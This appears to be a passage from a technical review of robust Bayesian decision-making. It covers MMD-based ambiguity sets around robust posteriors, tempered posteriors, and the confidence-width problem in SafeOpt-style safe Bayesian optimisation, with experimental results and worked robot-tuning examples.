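Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure separately how much the expected cost changes under the worst small change to the posterior and to the likelihood. The sensitivity to the posterior vanishes once learning has removed the uncertainty about the parameter, but the sensitivity to the likelihood need not. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) also makes this separation, using an ambiguity set for doubt about which model is right and a KL adjustment for doubt about the whole model class.

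### Centring the set on a robust prediction

*Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) replaces both the posterior and the KL divergence. Its method, DRO-RoBAS, builds on the nonparametric learning posterior that Lyddon, Walker and Holmes introduced in 2018. An ordinary posterior describes uncertainty about a parameter and assumes that some parameter is correct. The nonparametric version describes uncertainty about the distribution that produces the data, and then maps each candidate distribution to the parameter that fits it best.

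Its prior is a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution from a short list of outcomes to outcomes of any kind. The prior consists of a guess $F$ at the data distribution and a number $\alpha$, the count of imaginary observations that the guess is worth. After $n$ real observations the posterior is another Dirichlet process, centred on

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}F+\frac{n}{\alpha+n}P_n,$$

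where $P_n$ puts probability $1/n$ on each recorded outcome. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) points out that Lyddon and colleagues had no systematic way to choose the number of imaginary observations. Dellaporta and colleagues set $\alpha=0$ in their experiments, which removes the prior's influence.

The method then takes five steps, of which the first three make up the posterior bootstrap:

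1. Give every record a random weight. With $\alpha=0$, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) explains, it is enough to draw an independent exponential random number for each record and divide by the total.
2. Find the parameter whose model is closest to the reweighted data.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. The fitted parameters are samples from the robust posterior.
4. Average the corresponding models to get a robust predictive distribution $\hat P$.
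5. Take as the ambiguity set every distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of $\hat P$.

Steps 2 and 5 measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical outcomes and almost 0 for outcomes far apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

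$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')].$$

The distance is small when draws from $P$ resemble draws from $Q$ as much as draws from the same distribution resemble each other. Estimating it requires only samples, so the method also works for simulators without an explicit likelihood.

The bounded kernel makes the fit robust. Under the shop's normal model, a recorded demand of 75 adds 50 to the negative log-likelihood at the true mean, and a demand mistyped as 7,500 adds more than a million. The ordinary posterior has to move a long way to reduce that penalty. With the Gaussian kernel, both records are unlike the rest of the data, so they affect the fit about equally. MMD also stays finite for outcomes that the model excludes, so a large enough ball can include a jam that no model allows.

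The solver finds the worst case over the ball by constructing a smooth function that is at least as high as the cost for every outcome. It minimises that function's average under $\hat P$ plus $\varepsilon$ times a measure of the function's roughness. But Dellaporta and colleagues enforce the condition at only 200 outcomes. Dropping it elsewhere can only lower the minimum, so the computed worst case may be too optimistic, particularly when outcomes have many dimensions.

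### The radius the guarantee needs

The coverage theorem for DRO-RoBAS assumes a bounded kernel and independent records drawn from $P^\star$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over repeated datasets,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P^\star,\hat P)\ \le\ \min_\theta \mathrm{MMD}(P_\theta,P^\star)+C_n .$$

If the ball's radius is at least as large as the right-hand side, the ball contains the truth, so each decision's worst-case cost over the ball is an upper bound on its true expected cost.

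The term $C_n$ is known and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For a Gaussian kernel with $\alpha=0$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formulas in the proof give about $9.7/\sqrt n$, which is 0.97 for 100 records and 2.1 for 20. No two distributions can be more than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart under this kernel, so the certified ball for 20 records contains every distribution. Reducing $C_n$ to 0.1 takes about 9,500 records.

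The other term, the distance from the truth to the best model in the class, is the size of the misspecification, and it is unknown. Dellaporta and colleagues say their theorem can set the radius if someone can reasonably approximate this distance. With independent records that is possible, because the MMD between $P^\star$ and the recorded outcomes is at most about $3.4/\sqrt n$ with 95% probability, by the same argument as in their proof. Adding that margin to the distance from the best model to the data therefore gives an upper limit on the misspecification.

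But a planner who accepts this argument could centre the ball on the data and skip the model. With 100 records, a radius of about 0.34 would be enough, with no unknown term to add. The coverage theorem alone is therefore no reason to prefer a robust posterior to the raw data. That preference is justified only if the model carries useful information or some of the records are wrong.

Huber's contamination model describes wrong records. It assumes that the data come from

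$$P^\star=(1-\eta)P_{\theta_0}+\eta Q,$$

so a share $\eta$ of the records comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, and the decision maker cares only about the clean distribution $P_{\theta_0}$, which does belong to the class. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that $\hat P$ then lies within $4\eta+2C_n$ of the clean distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound holds wherever the outliers fall. With 20% contamination and unlimited data it is 0.8, more than half the largest possible distance. The contaminated distribution itself is never more than $2\eta$ from the clean one, so this theorem does not show an advantage over the raw data either. In practice the robust fit can do much better than its bound, because it almost ignores outliers that lie far from everything else.

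Whether it is safe to ignore outliers depends on what caused them. Suppose a robot usually stops in about one metre but needs five metres the 10% of the time its wheels slip on oil. Its average stopping distance is about 1.4 metres, but a robust fit of a normal model may put it close to one. The data would look the same if the long distances were sensor faults. The robust fit is better if they are faults, but if they are real, it ignores the events that a safety guarantee is meant to cover.

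The theorem also offers no protection when the data describe the wrong population. In the hazard example, a single harm rate of 0.038 fits the pooled records perfectly, so the misspecification term is zero and the certified ball shrinks around 0.038, although the rate in context B is 0.20.

### What the experiments found

Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate the method with a normal model and training data that contain 20% outliers. For each of the three ambiguity sets, they compare how far the true distribution and a "pathological" one, whose mean is too high, lie from the centre.

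| Ambiguity set | Distance to the true distribution | Distance to the pathological distribution |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-BAS, expectation set (KL) | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DRO-BAS, predictive set (KL) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| DRO-RoBAS (MMD) | 0.55 | 0.65 |

KL and MMD have different scales, so only the order within each row matters. Any DRO-BAS ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains the pathological one. A RoBAS ball can contain the true distribution and exclude the pathological one, but only if its radius is between 0.55 and 0.65.

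Their main tests use the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. The seller sees 20 past demands. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times and recorded the mean and variance of the cost on new data.

In one experiment, demand was centred on 10 half the time and on 60 the other half, but the model assumed a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. An ordinary posterior concentrates around 35, a level of demand that almost never occurs. A seller who trusts it orders about 38 units and pays about 130 on average, while the best order is about 59 units and costs about 86. DRO-BAS and Bayesian DRO needed very large radii to correct for this. The robust posterior had two peaks, even though each model in the class has only one, and RoBAS did far better.

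An MMD ball centred on the raw data, which uses no model and so cannot be affected by a wrong one, did as well as RoBAS or better. With one product, it had a slightly lower average cost than RoBAS at most radii below 1, though RoBAS had a lower variance. With five products, the ball centred on the data had both a lower average cost and a lower variance.

One contamination experiment used the shop's numbers, with clean demand centred on 25 and outliers centred on 75, and another used exponential demand. The test data were clean. Without contamination, both versions of DRO-BAS beat RoBAS and the empirical ball, because a correct model makes good use of 20 records. When 10% or 20% of the training records were outliers, RoBAS had the best combination of mean and variance.

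The task in the portfolio experiment was to divide money among five assets, three of them contaminated, after 100 observations. Contamination worsened the returns of DRO-BAS and Bayesian DRO but did not affect RoBAS. At 10% contamination, the empirical ball did worse than RoBAS for radii below 0.2 and about as well for larger ones. At that level, then, a wide enough MMD ball is robust without the robust posterior, which helps mainly when the ball is small. The gap at small radii was wider at 20% contamination.

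RoBAS is also slow. In the newsvendor tests it took 260 to 310 seconds to solve one problem, compared with 2 to 6 seconds for the empirical ball and less than 1.5 seconds for DRO-BAS. Much of DRO-BAS's advantage over Bayesian DRO is computational. In an earlier newsvendor test with a correct model and 200 repetitions, Dellaporta and colleagues found that DRO-BAS had a lower mean and variance when each method could draw only 25 or 100 samples from its model, but that the two were about equal with 900 samples.

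These results all measure decision quality across a range of radii, not how often the worst-case cost was a valid upper bound. Someone who needs a 95% guarantee would still have to pick the radius before seeing the test data.

### Tempered and generalised posteriors

A planner can also repair the posterior without a Dirichlet process. Jewson starts from a result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) that gives Bayes' rule a meaning even when every model is wrong. The posterior is the distribution $q$ over parameters that minimises

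$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ell(\text{data},\theta)\big]+D(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards staying near the prior. Any other loss gives a generalised posterior, proportional to the prior times $e^{-\ell}$.

The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$, known as the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior and normalizing. The result is called a tempered posterior. With $w=0.1$, ten records count as much as one record does in the standard posterior.

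Tempering works when the posterior has the right centre but the wrong width. For the position sensor whose error has three times the assumed standard deviation, setting $w=1/9$ makes the 95% interval three times as wide and raises its coverage from 49% to 95%. But if the sensor is also twice as precise as assumed in another direction, one weight cannot fix both errors, because that direction requires $w=4$. Jewson describes alternatives that adjust the shape of the likelihood so that the posterior's variance matches the estimate's variance in every direction.

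Tempering does little to correct a posterior centred on the wrong value. In the hazard example with a flat prior, the estimate still converges to 0.038 when $w=0.1$. Tempering only delays the agent's certification of the action, from about 930 records to about 9,300.

Grünwald's SafeBayes chooses the weight from the data. For each candidate weight, it goes through the records in order, draws a parameter from the tempered posterior based on the earlier records, and scores how well that one model predicts the next record. It keeps the weight with the lowest average loss. Scoring single models instead of their average guards against the hypercompression in Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example. But SafeBayes selects for good prediction, and a weight that predicts well may not give 95% coverage. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that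 existing methods for choosing the weight reflect different goals. An ambiguity set needs one of the methods Jewson lists as targeting coverage.

Changing the loss also moves the centre. Losses based on MMD or other robust divergences limit the influence of an outlier. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) measures this with a posterior breakdown point, the number of arbitrarily bad observations needed to make the posterior arbitrarily bad. One such observation is enough for the ordinary posterior of a normal mean with a flat prior.

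A new loss has no natural scale, and doubling it leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged but narrows the posterior by a factor of about 1.4. The posterior's credible regions therefore can't be interpreted until someone calibrates them. The posterior bootstrap avoids this problem because the random reweighting of the records determines the spread. Dellaporta and colleagues suggest using generalised posteriors in their ambiguity sets and note that their worst-case formula holds for any posterior, but they did not test the combination.

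### From one decision to a sequence

Several recent papers apply parts of this approach to problems where the agent acts repeatedly. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) studies an agent that searches for the highest point of an unknown function. The agent models the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Raising the likelihood to a power $w$ is equivalent to replacing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2/w$, so a smaller $w$ keeps the agent uncertain for longer. In a one-dimensional example, an agent with $w=0.1$ had found the region of the highest peak after ten steps, while agents with $w=0.5$ and $w=1$ were still searching around a lower peak.

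Li and Luo prove bounds on the agent's total loss for a fixed weight. The bounds imply that stronger tempering does not always help, since an agent that barely learns from its data also incurs losses. Li and Luo also propose lowering the weight whenever prediction errors are larger than the model implies, but they do not prove a finite-time loss bound for this adaptive version. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes the same trade-off for agents that explore by sampling from a posterior over value functions. These agents explore too little if the posterior narrows too fast and too much if it narrows too slowly.

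*Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a full reinforcement learning method. The method models the environment with neural-network simulators and updates a generalised posterior after every episode, using a score for how closely simulated transitions match the real ones. This posterior does not depend on a likelihood. The agent then chooses the policy with the best average return over several posterior samples, without building an ambiguity set or optimising for the worst case.

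In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2025) apply a risk measure such as CVaR to the uncertainty about the transitions at every step, but use an ordinary posterior. They prove that this posterior converges to the true transition probabilities of the training environment. As it converges, the margin for model uncertainty disappears, including any margin the agent might need if the deployment environment differs from training.

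In control problems, *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) places an ambiguity set around the prior only, to avoid excessive caution. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026) places one around an estimate the investor keeps updating. Because this set changes as data arrive, a plan that is optimal against the current set may not be optimal against later ones. The 2026 paper solves this problem for continuous-time investment by making the set depend on the current estimate in a way the planner can anticipate.

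None of these methods plans against an MMD ball around a robust posterior over transitions, but such planning looks feasible. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary chooses a distribution over transition probabilities and the environment draws from it every period, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, because only the distribution's mean matters. A separate ball for each state and action would therefore fit the robust Bellman operator. Romao, Hota and Abate used MMD balls around data in dynamic programming in 2023.

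The radius is harder to set. A problem with 20 states and two actions has 40 state-action pairs, and splitting a 5% error probability among them raises the number of records needed for $C_n=0.1$ to about 14,700 per pair. The unknown misspecification term would also differ between pairs, and its effect on the return can grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If each worst-case calculation took as long as in the newsvendor tests, 100 passes over the 40 pairs would take about two weeks.

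The coverage theorem also assumes independent records, whereas each state an agent visits depends on the previous state and the agent's choices. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points to a 2009 result by Shalizi that gives conditions for a posterior to converge on dependent data when every hypothesis is wrong, but this convergence does not provide a radius for the ambiguity set. The agent's choices can also reinforce a wrong belief. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses agents that sample a model from their posterior and act on it. When each of two wrong models recommends an action whose results support that same model, the agent eventually settles permanently on one of them, which may be the worse one. Reweighting the agent's records cannot correct this, because they contain too few trials of the other action.

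## SafeOpt and the cost of guessing the confidence width

Li and Luo's agent could try any input while it searched for the highest point of an unknown function. An engineer tuning a real machine can't, because one bad setting can wreck it. Suppose the warehouse robot has a steering gain $x$ between 0 and 1, and a score $f(x)$ measures how steadily it drives. If the score is below 0, the robot swerves into the shelves. The engineer wants to find the gain with the highest score without ever trying one that scores below 0.

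Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed the SafeOpt algorithm for this problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt computes a band of plausible scores around a posterior mean and uses the bottom of the band to decide which gains are safe to try. The functions inside the band form an ambiguity set, and the band's width has the same role as the radius in robust planning. The safety proof gives a formula for this width, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a guess instead.

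### Gaussian process regression

SafeOpt's prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. The prior mean is usually zero everywhere. The covariance between the values at two inputs is a kernel $k(x,x')$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, usually called the squared exponential kernel in this field,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

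where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance falls as the inputs move apart.

After $t$ trials at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the posterior at each input $x$ is again normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $y_t$ lists the noisy results, $K_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of trials, $k_t(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each trial, and $\lambda$ is the model's assumed noise variance.

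Suppose the robot has made one trial, at a gain of 0.5, and scored 2. With $\ell=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the posterior mean at 0.5 is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At a gain of 0.6 the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

The variance formula does not include the results $y_t$. If the kernel and $\lambda$ stay fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the trials took place, so erratic results do not widen the band. The standard deviation would still be 0.48 if the first score had been 20.

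### The norm of a function

Each kernel has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its norm, which for a finite sum is

$$\lVert f\rVert_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

A function has a large norm if its values are large in magnitude or change quickly compared with the length scale. With $\ell=0.2$, a function that falls from 1 to −1 between two gains 0.2 apart has a norm of at least 2.3. If the gains are 0.05 apart, the norm is at least 8.1.

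The norm limits how wrong the posterior mean can be. When there is no noise,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\lVert f\rVert_k\,\sigma_t(x),$$

and for every $x$ there is a function that reaches this limit. That function is zero at every input tried so far and moves away from zero in between, so the trials cannot distinguish it from a function that is zero everywhere. If all the engineer knows is that the norm is at most 10, the band has to extend ten standard deviations on either side of the mean, even with perfect measurements.

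### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

The user gives SafeOpt a kernel, a safety threshold $h$, a starting set of inputs known to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how steeply the function can change (a Lipschitz constant). Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute the interval $\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ for every input, and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call its ends $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$.
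2. Certify an input $x'$ as safe if some input $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$.
3. Find the expanders, which are safe inputs whose upper bound is high enough that a good result there might certify something new. For an expander $x$, some uncertified $x'$ satisfies $u_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$.
4. Find the potential maximisers, which are safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
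5. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the input with the widest interval.

Let $L=10$ and $h=0$ for the robot. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound at the first gain is 1.78, which certifies every gain within 0.178 of it. With $\beta=10$, the lower bound is 0.99, and the certified range shrinks to about 0.1 on each side. A version of SafeOpt popular in robotics drops $L$ and certifies a gain when its own lower bound is above the threshold. Its certified range is 0.16 on each side with $\beta=2$ and only 0.03 with $\beta=10$.

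If the lower bound at a safe input $x$ is correct, then $f(x')\ge f(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge\ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$, so every input that step 2 certifies is safe. The argument carries over from each round to the next as long as all the intervals contain the true function. SafeOpt also eventually finds an input close to the best one it can reach safely, but it never reaches a better gain that lies beyond a wide stretch of unsafe ones.

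SafeOpt intersects the confidence intervals for each input across rounds, so if one interval misses the true score at an input, every later intersection there misses it too.

### Why the posterior variance is not enough

The proof needs a number $\beta_t$ for which

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\ \text{ for all }x\text{ and all }t\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Intervals of two posterior standard deviations don't guarantee that every interval is correct in every round with probability $1-\delta=0.95$. A normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but this applies to one input in one round. If the errors at 20 inputs were independent, all 20 intervals would be correct only 39% of the time. SafeOpt also chooses each trial after seeing the earlier results, so errors in those results influence which input it tries next.

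The proof also needs coverage of one fixed function $f$, whereas a credible band reaches its stated probability only on average over the prior.

How much a guessed confidence width matters depends on which functions the confidence band has to cover. In one experiment, Sui and colleagues drew 100 functions from the Gaussian process prior on a grid of 2,500 inputs, and SafeOpt was very unlikely to try an unsafe input. By the union bound, multiplying the posterior standard deviation by about 4.3 is enough to cover all 2,500 inputs in one round with 95% posterior probability. But a function drawn from the prior on this grid has a norm of about 50, because its squared norm follows a chi-squared distribution with 2,500 degrees of freedom. A band that covers every function with a norm of 50 has to be more than ten times as wide as one that covers most draws from the prior.

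### A valid formula for the width

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a bound that follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. If the function has a norm of at most $B$, a valid width is

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta},$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the trials made so far. The first term covers errors due to the shape of the function, and the second covers errors due to noise. To use the formula, the engineer needs to supply the following:

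- $B$ has to be a true upper limit on the norm. It is a property of the unknown function, and the engineer has to know it before the first trial.
- $R$ limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. A wheel that occasionally slips on oil could violate this.
- The kernel has to be one whose space contains the function. Given the kernel, a computer can work out the determinant from the locations of the trials. It grows as the trials become more numerous and more spread out.
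- $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are the engineer's choice.

Fiedler and colleagues' main experiments used noise of at most 0.01, $\lambda=\delta=0.01$ and 20 trials. The noise term is then between 0.4 and 1.0, wherever the trials are located. With a norm of 10, the width is between 10.4 and 11.0, and nearly all of it comes from the norm.

The formula in the original SafeOpt paper is far more conservative, because it multiplies the noise term by 300 before taking a square root. With a norm of 10, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta=0.01$, the first interval extends about 260 standard deviations in each direction. Under this kernel, a function with a norm of 10 always stays between −10 and 10, so the interval excludes no possible value. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that such large constants, and the difficulty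 of evaluating a later improvement, may explain why programmers guessed the width instead.

No constant confidence width works for every kernel. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) settled a question open since 2021 by constructing a kernel for which every valid width has to keep growing. For one version of this kernel, the noise term grows like the fourth root of the number of trials, so it roughly triples between 20 trials and 2,000. The proof uses an adversarial rule for picking trials, and SafeOpt's rule may be less harmful. It is still unknown whether the growth is necessary for the squared exponential kernel. When the inputs do not depend on the noise in earlier results, logarithmic growth is enough under suitable conditions on the kernel.

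### What happened when the width was a guess

Published implementations fixed $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested the value 2 in otherwise favourable conditions. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 from a squared exponential kernel. For each function they simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the confidence band.

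On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A count between 0 and 10,000 with this average cannot have a standard deviation above about 4,450, so the guess must have worked nearly always for many functions and failed nearly always for others. The range of inputs checked is unclear. The preprint describes a check over inputs from −2 to 2 with measurements only between 0 and 1, while Fiedler and colleagues' journal version defines the functions on the interval from 0 to 1. If the wider range is right, some of the failures occurred far from any data.

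A confidence band can miss the function without causing an unsafe query, such as when it underestimates a high score, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a slope limit 10% above the steepest slope they measured. On one function, SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ made unsafe queries in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. Real-β-SafeOpt, which uses the valid formula and the true norm, made none in 10,000 runs on the same function.

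The full results cover 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. Final performance is how far the algorithm's best guess moved from the threshold toward the function's maximum, as a fraction of the distance between them.

| Width | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
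| Formula, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The 2,862 failures came from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average rate was 3.95%. Someone tuning a single machine does not know which kind of function it has, so the worst case is the relevant figure for a safety guarantee. The guarantee can fail even when the average is within the limit. With the norm set to 2.5, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, within the 1% the formula was supposed to allow, but on one function the rate reached 13.4%.

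With the valid width, 30% of runs never started exploring, even when the algorithm was given the exact norm, which no real user would have. Doubling the norm as a precaution raised this to 68%. Fiedler and colleagues warn against directly comparing the performance of the fixed and valid widths, because only the valid version addresses the original problem.

### The success of fixed constants on real robots

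Engineers can defend tuned constants by pointing to reported successes. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to a quadrotor, starting from one safe controller. Fiedler and colleagues list it among the successes with $\beta=2$ and accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt's problem does not allow a tuning phase, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial. If engineers find a good constant for the confidence width by trial and error, the unsafe trials have already happened. If they borrow one that worked on other machines, they have no guarantee that it suits theirs. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice these algorithms produce "cautious" behaviour and do not enforce hard safety constraints. Cautious behaviour may be enough in a laboratory where a crash only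 ends an experiment, and for such cases they recommend methods designed to tolerate a few crashes.

The uneven failure rates also explain how the successes can be consistent with the simulations. If a constant works perfectly on 90% of robots and fails on the rest, five teams that each try it on a different robot have a 59% chance of all succeeding.

The same difficulty applies to more recent hardware results. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned the six gains of an electric motor's controllers without violating the hard limits on its signals. They state that their guarantee depends on the kernel, its calibration, and the bounds on the norm and the noise, but one set of trials without a violation does not confirm any of these.

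### A wrong norm and a wrong kernel

The runs with $\beta=2$ test only the effect of guessing the confidence width. The kernel and slope limit were right and the noise was simple, so the failures came from replacing a valid calculation with a constant. A wrong norm or kernel is a different kind of error, because the engineer can apply the formula exactly as written and still get an invalid confidence band.

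The experiment that assumes a norm of 2.5 isolates the effect of misjudging the norm. Unsafe queries occurred in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the same function that produced the 2,862 failures. At the settings of the main experiments, a norm of 2.5 gives a width between 2.9 and 3.5, so underestimating the norm by a factor of four produces about the same confidence band as guessing a width of 3.

Avoiding this error is hard because engineers have no practical way to find an upper bound on the norm. Measurements can give a lower bound, as with the function that falls from 1 to −1, but the norm could be larger if the function wiggles between the measured inputs. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Choosing a very cautious value doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody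 can tell how large it should be, and SafeOpt gets stuck if it is too large.

Newer methods have improved other parts of the formula. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the noise term with a bound computed from noise samples but keeps the norm term. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a valid width that adapts to the data but also assumes a known limit on the norm.

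A wrong kernel can make the norm bound wrong as well. Fiedler and colleagues tested this separately, using a rougher family called Matérn kernels. They report that when the regression assumed a length scale four times the true one, unsafe queries occurred in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These two figures cannot both be correct, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either would be far above the permitted 1%. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, quadrupling the length scale can make the norm of the same function up to eight times as large. If the norm is 10 under the correct kernel, an engineer could therefore need a bound as high as 80 under the assumed one.

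The problem can be worse with squared exponential kernels, because a function from the space of a kernel with a short length scale may not belong to the space of one with a longer length scale. It then has no finite norm there, so the formula gives no valid width for any $B$. Many programs also re-estimate the length scale during the search, so the space assumed to contain the function changes from round to round. Fiedler and colleagues left this out of their experiments and regard it as an additional risk. For safety, they propose replacing the norm with limits on the slope and the noise, which engineers are more likely to know.

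## Safe optimisation under weaker assumptions

SafeOpt uses its posterior both to decide which inputs are safe and to choose among them. A wrong kernel or norm endangers the robot only if it leads SafeOpt to classify an unsafe input as safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore used the posterior only to choose among inputs that a simpler rule has certified as safe. Other researchers still use the posterior to decide which inputs are safe, but either estimate the norm from the trials or widen the confidence band after each unsafe trial.

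### Certifying inputs from slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues call their algorithm Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It keeps SafeOpt's slope limit $L$ and adds a limit $E$ on the error of any measurement. If a trial at $x$ gave the result $y$, the true score there is at least $y-E$, and the score at another input $x'$ can be lower by at most $L\,|x-x'|$. LoSBO certifies $x'$ when

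$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h .$$

In the example of the robot's steering gain, $L=10$, the threshold is $h=0$, and the first trial, at 0.5, scored 2. If the measurement error is at most 0.1, the true score at 0.5 is at least 1.9, so the score at 0.6 is at least 0.9 and the robot may try it. At 0.7 the lower bound is −0.1, so the robot may not try that gain yet. If the robot tries 0.6 and measures a score of 1.5, the lower bound at 0.7 rises to $1.5-0.1-1=0.4$, and LoSBO certifies that gain as safe.

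If both limits are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees safety only with high probability. The ambiguity set contains all functions that respect the two limits and fit the measurements, and it needs no prior. The constant $\beta$ no longer affects safety, so engineers can tune it freely, even during a search.

They can also re-estimate the kernel's length scale as they go. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations in 2019 that they traced to wrong Gaussian process settings. Many safe optimisation studies have since kept these settings fixed, although it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function.

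In the test that Fiedler and colleagues used for SafeOpt, LoSBO made no unsafe queries, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm failed to start in 30.4% of runs and reached a final performance of 82.5%.

The difference comes largely from how much each method subtracts before certifying an input as safe. After one trial, the valid confidence band in these tests extends about 1.03 below the posterior mean at the input just tried, whereas LoSBO subtracts 0.02 from the measurement. LoSBO also used $\beta=2$, the value that led SafeOpt to query unsafe inputs, but in LoSBO an overconfident band only changes which certified input is tried next.

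Quadrupling the assumed length scale, which had made Real-β-SafeOpt unsafe, also hurt its performance more than it hurt LoSBO's. Setting the length scale to one fifth of the true value hurt the performance of both algorithms more than quadrupling it did. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference as long as the length scale was right.

The value 0.02 is twice the largest possible error in these tests. If $E$ equals the largest error, a safe input close to the threshold can still produce a measurement below the threshold, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. Doubling $E$ prevents these false alarms but makes the certified range slightly smaller.

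There is no proof that LoSBO eventually finds the best input it can safely reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on the interaction between the posterior and the safe set, which LoSBO removes by design. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they found none in their experiments.

### When the slope limit is wrong

Suppose the robot's score actually falls by 20 per unit of gain between 0.5 and 0.7. At a gain of 0.65 the true score is −1, but LoSBO computes a bound of 0.4 and lets the robot try that gain. A cautious engineer could set $L=40$ instead. This would shrink the certified range around the first gain from 0.19 on each side to less than 0.05.

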